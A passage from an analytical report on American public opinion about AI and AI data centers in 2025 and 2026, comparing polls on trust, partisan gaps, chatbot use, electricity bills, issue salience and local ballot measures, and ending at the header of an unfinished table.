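Young adults also lost trust in the companies using AI. In the Bentley survey, the share of adults under 30 who had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell less, from 31% to 27%, and stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

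Young adults are not the most negative age group on every question, however. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of Generation Z (adults born in 1997 or later) were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of both millennials and baby boomers. Generation Z was also exactly as likely as adults in general to be excited about it. In a separate survey of voters, those aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think the use of AI was moving too quickly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Young adults do stand out for their pessimism about AI's effects. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and over.

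### A gap between the parties

AI was slow to become a partisan subject. By 2025, Pew found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described AI as "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests.

In 2026 polls, Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI. The gap is partly in how strongly people felt, since 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told ABC that AI was bad for society.

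Independents' views of AI have mostly been closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. In ABC's poll, 58% of independents called AI bad for society. Fox News (2026) found in April that 64% of independent voters viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 61% of Democrats. Loyalty to the Democratic Party can't fully explain independents' hostility. It may be just as accurate to say that the public in general has turned against AI and that Republicans have done so less.

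It is harder to show that the gap is new, because these questions differ from the one on which Pew found parity. The parties may have diverged since 2025, or the newer questions may bring out a difference that Pew's does not. The few repeated questions suggest a real divergence, though each has a weakness. In Axios' reputation rankings with Harris, a 12-point party gap opened up over OpenAI, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok widened too. But opinions of a company also reflect its owner and its politics. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of only one point.

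In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Both shares are surprisingly high, given that Gallup and Quinnipiac recorded clear increases in negative views during that period. People are poor judges of how their opinions have changed, and Axios did not report how many said they had become more negative, so the nine-point difference between the parties is more informative than either share.

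Gottfried and colleagues also found that Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, another reversal since 2024. A Republican administration took office between the two surveys, so the answers may reflect views of Donald Trump more than views of AI. On one of Gallup's measures, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, Republicans had the largest drop of any political group, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting.

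### More use, lower regard

Americans grew more negative about AI while using it much more. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in summer 2024. In 2024, Pew asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, and in 2026 it asked whether people *ever use* them. The older wording should have counted anyone who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the change in the question probably did not inflate the increase.

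Other surveys found the same trend over shorter periods. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while daily users rose from 14% to 21%. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. This suggests that many people found AI worth using even as their opinion of it worsened.

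Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally and 23% expected it to be good. In YouGov's poll, 46% expected negative effects on society and 31% expected positive ones, but for their own lives 28% expected negative effects and 31% positive. ABC found that 57% considered AI bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether it was good or bad for them. Balara's *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which half of voters considered AI good in day-to-day life, but only 37% considered it good for society.

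Americans turned against AI without coming to think it worked worse. In the Bentley survey, the share who said AI was worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now rated AI about equal to people. Trust in AI-generated information hardly changed in Quinnipiac's polls, where 75% in 2025 and 76% in 2026 said they could trust it only some of the time or hardly ever.

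Chatbot users also tend to report practical benefits. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults thought using chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% thought it hurt. Users were about evenly divided on relationships, with 6% of all adults reporting help and 7% reporting harm. These are people's own estimates, but they make it unlikely that bad personal experiences with chatbots caused the broader turn against AI.

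Knowing more about AI does not reliably reassure people either. Among adults who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be excited, by 44% to 12%, so greater knowledge seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds. The poll can't show which comes first, because worried people may read more about AI. Some people who claim to know a great deal may also overestimate their knowledge.

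### The polls of autumn 2026

By autumn, majorities gave negative answers in several new polls, but few of these had earlier results for comparison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 members of a probability-based panel, conducted from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans. The report gives no earlier figure.

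Other pollsters had asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters in Fox's January survey answered "too quickly". Pew found 63% in February, and The Economist and YouGov found 71% in May. These separate questions don't form a trend, but together with AP-NORC's they suggest that about six or seven in ten Americans thought AI was moving too fast throughout the year. Pew's 63% is close to AP-NORC's 64%, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among respondents who gave a view, 75% in Pew's survey and about 66% in AP-NORC's answered "too quickly".

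ABC's October question has no earlier published results either, and the closest match, a Fox question from November 2025, was asked only of registered voters. ABC's results are more useful for showing how strongly people felt. Seventeen percent of adults called AI extremely bad for society, and 2% called it extremely good. Among those under 30, 65% called it bad, compared with 53% of those 40 and over.

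In an NBC News (2026) poll of more than 7,000 adults, published on September 7, 70% were more worried than excited about AI. That is 18 points above Pew's June figure for a similar question, but the gap isn't evidence that worry rose 18 points over the summer. Pew's figure would also have been about 70% if everyone in its "equally" group had been made to choose and half had chosen worry.

Two autumn results can be compared with earlier ones. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of adults who were extremely or very concerned about that impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, largely because of Democrats. On a broader measure, Annenberg found no significant change in 2026 in how Americans expected AI to affect the country.

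The other result is favorable to AI. According to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably in early October and 45% unfavorably. In September, the figures were 42% and 51%. The six-point fall in unfavorable views is only slightly larger than chance would often produce between two samples of 1,000, and a month is too short to establish a trend. But the fall deserves as much weight as a six-point rise would, and it suggests that opinion could still move either way.

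## Opposition to data centers and the worry about electricity bills

Opinion of data centers changed far more in 2025 and 2026 than opinion of AI in general. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 51% of registered voters supported building data centers in their area in March 2025, and 26% opposed it. By April 2026, about 26% supported it and 65% opposed it. Negative answers to the general questions about AI have risen by at most 12 points since early 2025.

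Many of the first poll answers were probably not firmly held. Most voters said in early 2025 that they had heard little or nothing about data centers in their own communities. People's answers can change a lot while they are forming an opinion for the first time, which surely explains some of the rise in opposition.

### The steepest rises

Other pollsters also measured large changes. Heatmap has asked registered voters the same question four times (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asks Wisconsin voters whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. WisPolitics (2026) and The Center Square report its later Wisconsin results, and The Center Square also covers Marquette's national polls. In Virginia, a hub of the industry, the Washington Post and the Schar School repeated a question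 from 2023. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) describes the results.

| Pollster and population | Answer | Readings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, US registered voters | Oppose building data centers in their local area | 26% (Mar. 2025), 52% (Dec. 2025), 65% (Apr. 2026) | +39 points in a year |
| Heatmap, US registered voters | Would oppose a data center near where they live | 42% (Aug. 2025), 51% (Feb. 2026), 70% (May 2026), 75% (Aug. 2026) | +33 points in a year |
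| Marquette, Wisconsin registered voters | Costs outweigh benefits | 55% (Oct. 2025), 70% (Feb. 2026), 69% (Mar. 2026), 76% (July 2026), 78% (Aug. 2026) | +23 points in ten months |
| Marquette, US adults | Costs outweigh benefits | 62% (Jan. 2026), 69% (Apr. 2026) | +7 points in three months |
| Annenberg, US adult citizens | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (Feb. to Mar. 2026), 61% (June to July 2026) | +12 points in four months |
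| Washington Post and Schar School, Virginia registered voters | Comfortable with a new data center in their community | 69% (2023), 35% (Mar. 2026) | −34 points in three years |

In Change Research's polling, supporters of local data center construction outnumbered opponents by 25 points in March 2025 and trailed them by 16 in December, a net swing of 41 points. By April 2026 they trailed by 39 or 40 points, depending on the version of the question, which brought the total net swing to 64 or 65 points. The result often appears as a 40-point net swing in a year, for instance in Alberto's compilation, but that understates the change because the pollster's own phrase, "more than 40 percentage points", covers only the nine months to December 2025.

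The share opposed rose by 39 points, which is the better figure to compare with other polls. About two-thirds of that rise matches the fall in support, and the rest matches a fall in the share with no opinion, from 23% to about 10%. The first survey had 2,299 respondents (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*) and the last had 2,702, so the margin of error for the change is about three points, and chance can explain little of the rise.

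In Change Research's polling, opposition to building data centers anywhere in the United States also rose by 39 points, from 14% to 53%, and opposition to building them on property near the respondent's home rose from 40% to about 74%. Because opposition to data centers in the country as a whole grew just as fast as opposition to local ones, a dislike of having one nearby can't be the main reason for the change. People do object more the closer the data center is, and Gallup described Americans as having a "not in my backyard" attitude.

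The two steepest national series come from the same company. Embold Research runs Heatmap's polls, and Change Research describes Embold as its own research arm. A fault in how the company finds or weights respondents could therefore affect both series. Polls with better samples confirm that a large shift took place. The Virginia poll drew its 1,101 voters at random from a statewide voter list, and Annenberg uses a probability-based panel. But no other pollster's national series in the table goes back to 2025, so the evidence for the rise that year comes from one company.

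In Wisconsin, the 15-point rise between October and February is well outside the margin of error for the change, which is about six points. Marquette Law School (2026) reports that Charles Franklin, the poll's director, called it "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the poll's 14 years. But the October question mentioned that Microsoft had dropped a planned data center after community opposition, and the February question didn't. The reminder may have made opposition seem normal, in which case the true rise was larger than 15 points. It may also have reassured people that communities could stop a project they disliked, which would make the true rise smaller. The July question also left Microsoft out, but the six-point rise from February to July is about the size of the margin.

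The Virginia figures come from only two surveys, so they can't show when opinion fell. Along with support for new buildings, support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs fell over the same three years, from 61% to 37%.

Morning Consult's figures, which Alberto quotes, cover a much shorter period. Between October and November 2025, support for banning AI data centers near respondents' communities rose from 37% to 41%. Alberto calls this a nationwide ban in his conclusion but describes a local one in his summary of the poll. With about 2,200 voters in each survey, the margin of error for the change is about three points before weighting, so the rise is barely larger than chance would often produce.

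One poll had a very different result. In a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners that Axios (2026) published in July, 38% of respondents said they would support a data center near their home and 34% said they would oppose it. Annenberg found 14% in support that summer. A neutral option can't explain the difference, because supporters outnumbered opponents in the Milltown poll. Even in that poll, nearly half of respondents favored a temporary ban on construction and only 16% opposed one.

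### Democrats moved first, Republicans later

Wisconsin has the most detailed record of how views changed among each party's voters. The table shows the share of each group who said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits.

| Wisconsin registered voters | Oct. 2025 | Feb. 2026 | Mar. 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| Independents | 55% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
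| Democrats | 56% | 85% | 77% | 88% |

Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in their opposition in October. In The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025), Franklin linked this to the issue being new and candidates not yet having campaigned on it. Over the next four months, opposition rose by 29 points among Democrats and two among Republicans. From February to July, it rose by another 12 points among Republicans and three among Democrats. Opposition among Democrats dipped in March, possibly by chance, since each party's sample is only a few hundred people.

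Annenberg's national survey fits the second half of this sequence. Between late winter and summer, opposition to local data centers rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. The Trump administration had made building AI infrastructure a priority, which may have led Democrats to oppose data centers sooner, although none of these polls tested that. The administration's support can't explain why Republicans later turned against them too. By August, Heatmap found that opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats.

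Polls from 2025 are less consistent on how the parties differ. In December, 47% of Republican-leaning voters told Change Research they supported building data centers locally, compared with 24% of Democratic-leaning voters. But in Morning Consult's November poll, more Republicans than Democrats wanted a ban on them near their communities (47% to 41%). Polls often conflict like this when few people have thought much about an issue.

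### The same people, asked twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey is the best test of whether Americans turned against data centers because they were turning against AI. The center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 people taking part both times (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each time, it asked whether they would support or oppose new data centers in their area, and what effect they expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years.

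The last column of the table covers only the people who answered both times.

| Answer | Feb. to Mar. | June to July | Change between full samples (95% interval) | Within-person change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Support new data centers in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 points (−10.8 to −3.1) | −7.1 points (−10.1 to −4.0) |
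| Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 points (−5.1 to 2.3) |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 points (−0.3 to 7.1) |

If growing fear of AI had driven the opposition, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country should have risen too. The intervals are consistent with a rise of at most about two points in that share, but opposition to data centers rose by at least seven. Something more specific must have changed people's minds that spring, such as news about bills and water, a disputed project or the arguments of local campaigners.

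The increase was entirely in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.55, so many respondents must have changed their answers, some of them to ones more favorable to data centers.

In the summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed local data centers, nearly the same share as among people who had not used AI in the past month (64%). The two groups differed much more on AI's effect on the country, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to be negative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that how much people used AI at the time of the first survey did not predict their later opposition to data centers.

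Opposition to data centers could still be partly about AI. Even if dislike of AI didn't grow, it could have added to the opposition once people began to connect AI with data centers, which they had rarely thought about before. In Wisconsin in February, 79% of voters who thought AI was developing too quickly said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, compared with 45% of those who thought the pace was right or too slow.

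An experiment at the University of Virginia supports this connection. Researchers randomly assigned people to evaluate a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), respondents weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but treated a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry as a whole. This result is compatible with Annenberg's, because people can resent AI companies and still expect AI to do the country no harm.

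In an August release from ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First said that the rise in opposition since the start of the year reflected "growing concern about AI in general" as well as worries about water and energy. Annenberg's figures show no such growth in concern between its two surveys, at least in people's expectations about the country. A measure of anger at AI companies might have changed over the same months.

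### Why Gallup found 71% and Annenberg 49%

Gallup first asked about local data centers in March 2026, while Annenberg's first survey was under way. It found 71% opposed, 22 points more than Annenberg did. The most important difference between the surveys is probably the answer choices. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed new data centers, and 30% did. Gallup's interviewers read out only four choices, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and 3% gave no opinion (Gallup, 2026).

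The two surveys can be compared by counting only the people who took a side. In Annenberg's survey, 48.9% of respondents were opposed and 21.3% were supportive, so opponents made up 70% of that group. In Gallup's, they made up 72%. Measured this way, the gap in opposition between the surveys shrinks from 22 points to about three.

This calculation assumes that Annenberg's neutral group would have split the same way as everyone else if forced to choose. The neutral option doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the surveys, because 48% were *strongly* opposed in Gallup's, compared with 31% in Annenberg's. People with no firm view would be more likely to answer "somewhat" than "strongly" when pushed, so the lack of a neutral option in Gallup's survey should not by itself have added 17 points of strong opposition.

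Gallup's interview may have raised opposition somewhat. Earlier in the call, interviewers had asked how much respondents worried about environmental problems, including the impact of AI data centers. Gallup also interviewed by telephone, while nearly all of Annenberg's respondents answered online. The mention of AI in Gallup's question probably made little difference, because Change Research tested wordings with and without AI in April and found almost identical opposition to local construction. Gallup's format doesn't produce 71% opposition to everything, since 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey.

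The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey from June, used a question worded much like Gallup's but offered "no opinion" as a middle answer. About 65% of the more than 3,200 adults surveyed were opposed, and 45% of the whole sample were strongly opposed. Annenberg's summer survey, which also offered a middle answer, had nearly the same results, at 61% and 44%.

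### Are electricity bills the reason?

The Wall Street Journal listed energy prices among the three main concerns behind the backlash. In April, Gallup asked opponents of local data centers to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned heavy use of resources, with 18% naming energy and 18% naming water. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five cited local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land. A similar share mentioned economic costs, a category that includes utility bills but also the cost of living and the cost of building the data centers.

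Electricity bills are a common reason for opposing data centers, but not the dominant one. Fewer than four in ten opponents mentioned energy use or economic costs, and many of those probably weren't thinking of their bills, since a person can also object to a data center's electricity use because it strains the grid or burns more gas.

When a poll gives respondents a list of concerns, the ranking depends on the list. Change Research asked in December about three effects of data centers' energy use, and 65% of voters were very concerned about energy prices, compared with 51% for water, land and other local resources. Marquette asked Wisconsin voters to choose the two most important of five costs. Water use came first at 52%, followed by the statement that AI is not something we should develop (45%), the cost of electricity (35%), the need for new power plants (31%) and the loss of farmland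 (20%). In a July Fox News poll, energy and water ranked at the top and dislike of AI far below them (Alexander, 2026, *American opposition to AI grows*).

Advocacy groups' polls add little here. In a poll for Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, respondents choosing between pairs of concerns picked utility costs 64% of the time. ARI favors AI regulation, and in its Morning Consult survey, *Data Center National Polling* (2026), bills ranked first at 77%. But every other concern on the list scored at least 73%, so the survey doesn't show which one moved respondents.

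A better test is to compare people who worry about energy with people who don't, and Gallup found that the worried group was only slightly more likely to oppose data centers. Opposition was 73% among adults worried about the availability and affordability of energy and 65% among the rest, a gap of eight points. The gap was 26 points for worry about the quality of the environment, with 78% of worried adults opposed and 52% of the rest.

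The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans from November 2025, in which Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere tested several motives for supporting or opposing a local data center. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. That difference fell by about half when Ansolabehere accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and the community's quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

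"Quality of life" is vague, and some people may have been thinking of their bills when they answered, so this analysis could understate the effect of prices. The timing is stronger evidence, because the worry about energy came well before most of the opposition. Sixty-six percent already expected a data center to raise electricity prices when public support and opposition were almost equal. Even earlier, in March 2025, when only 26% of voters opposed local construction, Change Research found that nearly a third of the substantive comments people wrote about data centers mentioned energy demand.

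More people did come to blame data centers for their actual bills, however. In October 2025, 54% of voters told Morning Consult that AI data centers were very or somewhat responsible for rising household electricity prices, the lowest share for any factor on its list. The figure was 58% in November and later reached 69%, the Tampa Free Press reports. Blame rose over much the same period as opposition, which is the best evidence that bills helped to drive the change. But people who had come to dislike data centers for other reasons may also have become more willing to blame them for a higher bill.

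Data centers look less central in Pew's version of the question. In March 2026, three-quarters of adults said their home energy costs had risen in recent years. Among those people, 64% called utility companies' wish to make more money a major reason, and 43% said the same of data centers (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills*). Another 23% called data centers a minor reason, for a total of 66%, close to Morning Consult's figure. A quarter weren't sure. About a third of all adults therefore regarded data centers as a major cause of their own rising costs.

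Opposition also doesn't follow bills very closely from region to region. Kennedy and Kikuchi found that 56% of Northeasterners said their costs had risen a lot, compared with 43% in the Midwest and 40% in the South. In Gallup's survey that month, opposition to local data centers was lower in the East (68%) than in the Midwest (76%) or the South (75%). These regional samples are small, but they don't suggest that opposition is strongest where the most people report large increases. Gallup also found no meaningful difference in opposition by income, although higher bills are harder on poor households.

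Bills also can't explain the gap between the parties, because Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Pew that data centers were a major reason for their higher costs. They differed far more over the environment. Gallup found that 56% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers.

How much people had heard about data centers may have mattered as much as any single worry. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults about the effects of data centers, and 39% considered them mostly bad for the environment and 38% mostly bad for home energy costs. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers considered them bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. If people learn mainly about the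 drawbacks, opposition should grow as the subject gets more coverage. But in Marquette's Wisconsin poll, voters who had heard nothing about data centers were about as negative as those who had heard a lot, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation.

*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data center. Direct experience of noise and traffic is therefore a weak explanation for the national shift, though fear of them could still have contributed. This doesn't apply in the same way to electricity bills, because a data center can raise prices for customers hundreds of miles away on the same grid.

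Higher bills could turn supporters of data centers into opponents, at least in a hypothetical case. E&E News describes a poll in which respondents who had said they could support a data center were then told it would add $25 to their costs. Their support fell to 39%, and 48% said they would now oppose it. With a $50 increase, opposition reached almost 60%.

It is less clear that protecting people from higher bills would win opponents over. In ARI's poll, 58% of voters would allow, and 24% would stop, a project that paid the full cost of its electrical infrastructure, disclosed its electricity use and went through public review. But the question combined all three promises, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the promise about costs. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median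 answer was $10,000, enough to cover an extra $25 a month for 33 years, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. People can freely name high prices in a hypothetical question, but the answers suggest that many opponents want compensation for more than a higher bill.

### What data centers have done to bills

Electricity has become much more expensive, and data centers are one of several causes. Residential prices rose 27% between 2021 and 2025, according to federal figures cited by Kennedy and Kikuchi. Brookings (2026) reports that electric rates rose by an average of 7.1% in 2025, and by much more in Washington, D.C. (26.3%) and Pennsylvania (18.9%). It lists energy prices, infrastructure, extreme weather and environmental mandates as causes alongside data centers, and notes that experts disagree about how to rank them. Fortune (2026) also describes many causes, and reports that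 utilities asked state regulators for $9.4 billion in rate increases in the first three months of 2026.

The effect is clearest in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks, and the auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to $329 in two years. JBizNews' *Electric Bills Surge to Top of Midterm Agenda* reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed about 63% of the surge in the 2025-26 auction, or about $9.3 billion a year, to data centers. That is about $143 a year for each person PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

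Customers also pay for new power lines. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects, approved in 2024 in seven PJM states, whose only purpose was to connect private data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and NationofChange reports that utilities passed more than 95% of that on to all retail customers instead of charging the companies that requested the connections.

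A household can't easily work out how much data centers add to its electricity bill. At an event in Oneonta, New York, in August, a resident named Geoff Doyle said that data centers were affecting people "most immediately in our utility bills", and compared his October bill of $250 with a July bill of $529. Some of that increase may have come from air conditioning.

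## How much AI matters to voters

Polls can measure which side people take on an issue, how strongly they feel about it, and how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Someone may strongly oppose a data center near home and still vote for a member of Congress based on grocery prices.

When AI becomes more important to voters, it can look as if more of them have turned against it. Suppose the same 500 out of 1,000 voters dislike AI in both 2025 and 2026, but the number who consider it a top issue grows from 10 to 60. Regulators would receive more angry comments, more people would come to council meetings, and candidates would start to mention AI in their advertisements.

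Some new opposition comes from people who had no earlier view. In a June survey by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), one in five voters had heard nothing about data centers.

### The fastest riser of 39 issues

The main evidence that AI has come to matter more to voters comes from *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research. Over the previous year, AI had gained more importance than any of the other 38 issues, yet it ranked only 29th. The slides compare issues only over that year, so they can't show that AI's rise was "unprecedented", as the Wall Street Journal called it.

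Blue Rose doesn't explain in the slides how it built the ranking. Some pollsters ask people to rate the importance of each issue, and others ask them to pick a few from a list. A third method is to show people two issues at a time, ask which matters more, and score each issue by the share of matchups it wins.

An issue near the bottom has more room to rise under any of these methods. With matchups, an issue that wins 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that wins 20% can gain 80. An issue ranked first can't rise at all. AI was still 29th after the biggest rise on the list, so it probably started near the bottom.

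Sampling error may also have exaggerated AI's rise, because the largest of 39 measured gains is likely to be one that error pushed up. The rise is probably real, but it took AI from a very minor issue to a fairly minor one.

### ITIF's objection

The think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda*, called the Blue Rose slides "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF's best evidence is the last slide, where Blue Rose compares more than 1,000 videos by how much they increased support for Democrats and concludes that populist messages about AI worked better than messages on other topics. The sample script includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF said has no credible basis.

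Both organizations have interests in the matter. Blue Rose works for Democratic campaigns and their allies. Its clients have included Future Forward, the main super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) behind Kamala Harris in 2024, though Blue Rose doesn't name a client in the slides. ITIF has received funding from technology companies, including Google, and doesn't mention this in its article.

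ITIF is right that some of Blue Rose's questions were loaded. In one, respondents had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. They preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%. Someone who expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys had no suitable answer except "not sure". But when ITIF quoted the question, it left out the attractive part of the second option, that America would outcompete the rest of the world in AI.

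ITIF also argued that Blue Rose primed people by describing a rigged economy before measuring their views, but the published results don't support this. The 64% who agreed that America is "rigged for the elite" were answering a December 2025 survey, while the questions about AI come from separate surveys in January and March 2026.

ITIF also complained that Blue Rose played down an even split on AI's future (44% optimistic, 41% pessimistic) and led with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF did not mention a third result on that slide, that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic.

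Blue Rose does not appear to have replied publicly. The policy results, such as the 58% who put workers ahead of company profits, depend most on the disputed wording. The wording matters much less for the 57% who thought AI was moving too fast. That question also offered "the right pace" and "too slowly", and other pollsters got similar answers.

The ranking of 39 issues doesn't depend on the loaded questions either, and ITIF did not dispute it, but outsiders can't check the method. Blue Rose's larger claim that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat" is less well supported, because none of the published questions asked whether people blamed AI for high prices.

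### What people name without a list

Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which doesn't prompt them to think of AI as a list of 39 issues does. AI hardly came up in 2026, even though people could name more than one problem. "Advancement of computers/technology" drew 1% in April, August and September, and less than 0.5% in March, May, June and July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration.

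Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under other categories. Someone who expects AI to take their job might answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data center might complain about the cost of living. But the share of respondents who named unemployment fell from 3% in March to 1% in September, while education ranged from 1% to 3% and energy never exceeded 1%. The cost of living rose from 10% to 13%, which could include some anger about electricity bills, but that category also covers food and rent.

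Issues that decide some people's votes can score very low on Gallup's question. Abortion never exceeded 1% over the same months, and guns never reached 0.5%. The result shows that AI is not a leading national concern, but a small group of people may still care about it a great deal.

Few voters prioritized AI even when they could pick two top issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3. Six percent put AI among their top two issues, while 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

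That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two priorities. They are roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters who ranked AI that high. Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a priority.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Many people who call extinction "likely" in a poll may not hold that belief firmly. Either way, the headline's "don't care" goes too far, because someone can care about AI and still have two more urgent concerns.

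### Landslides on local ballots

In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers almost everywhere they were on the ballot. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of these and received 73% of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, cited in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), counted 40 wins out of 41. The totals may differ because the two counts treat related measures differently, such as four separate votes on rezoning land in Wilmington, Ohio.

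Voters opposed data centers most strongly when the ballot question was directly about them. According to Lundry, the side favoring restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers and 79% in votes on specific projects. It averaged 51% in votes on five procedural rules that did not mention data centers. Its one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

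These landslides are good evidence of which side local voters took, but weaker evidence of how much they cared, because even people who hardly cared could vote against a data center with no extra effort once they were at the polls. The places were also not typical of the country, since many had a project or a local dispute that put the question on the ballot.

Wilmington is better evidence of strong feeling. Residents gathered enough signatures to force votes on the rezonings, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn them even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

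### One election, many answers

Estimates of how much data centers and AI affected votes for Congress depend heavily on how pollsters asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects results from before the vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an October NBC poll, while Lundry and Mills report surveys from around and after Election Day. The table also includes results from Gallup and The Argument.

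| Pollster | What respondents could say | Share choosing AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
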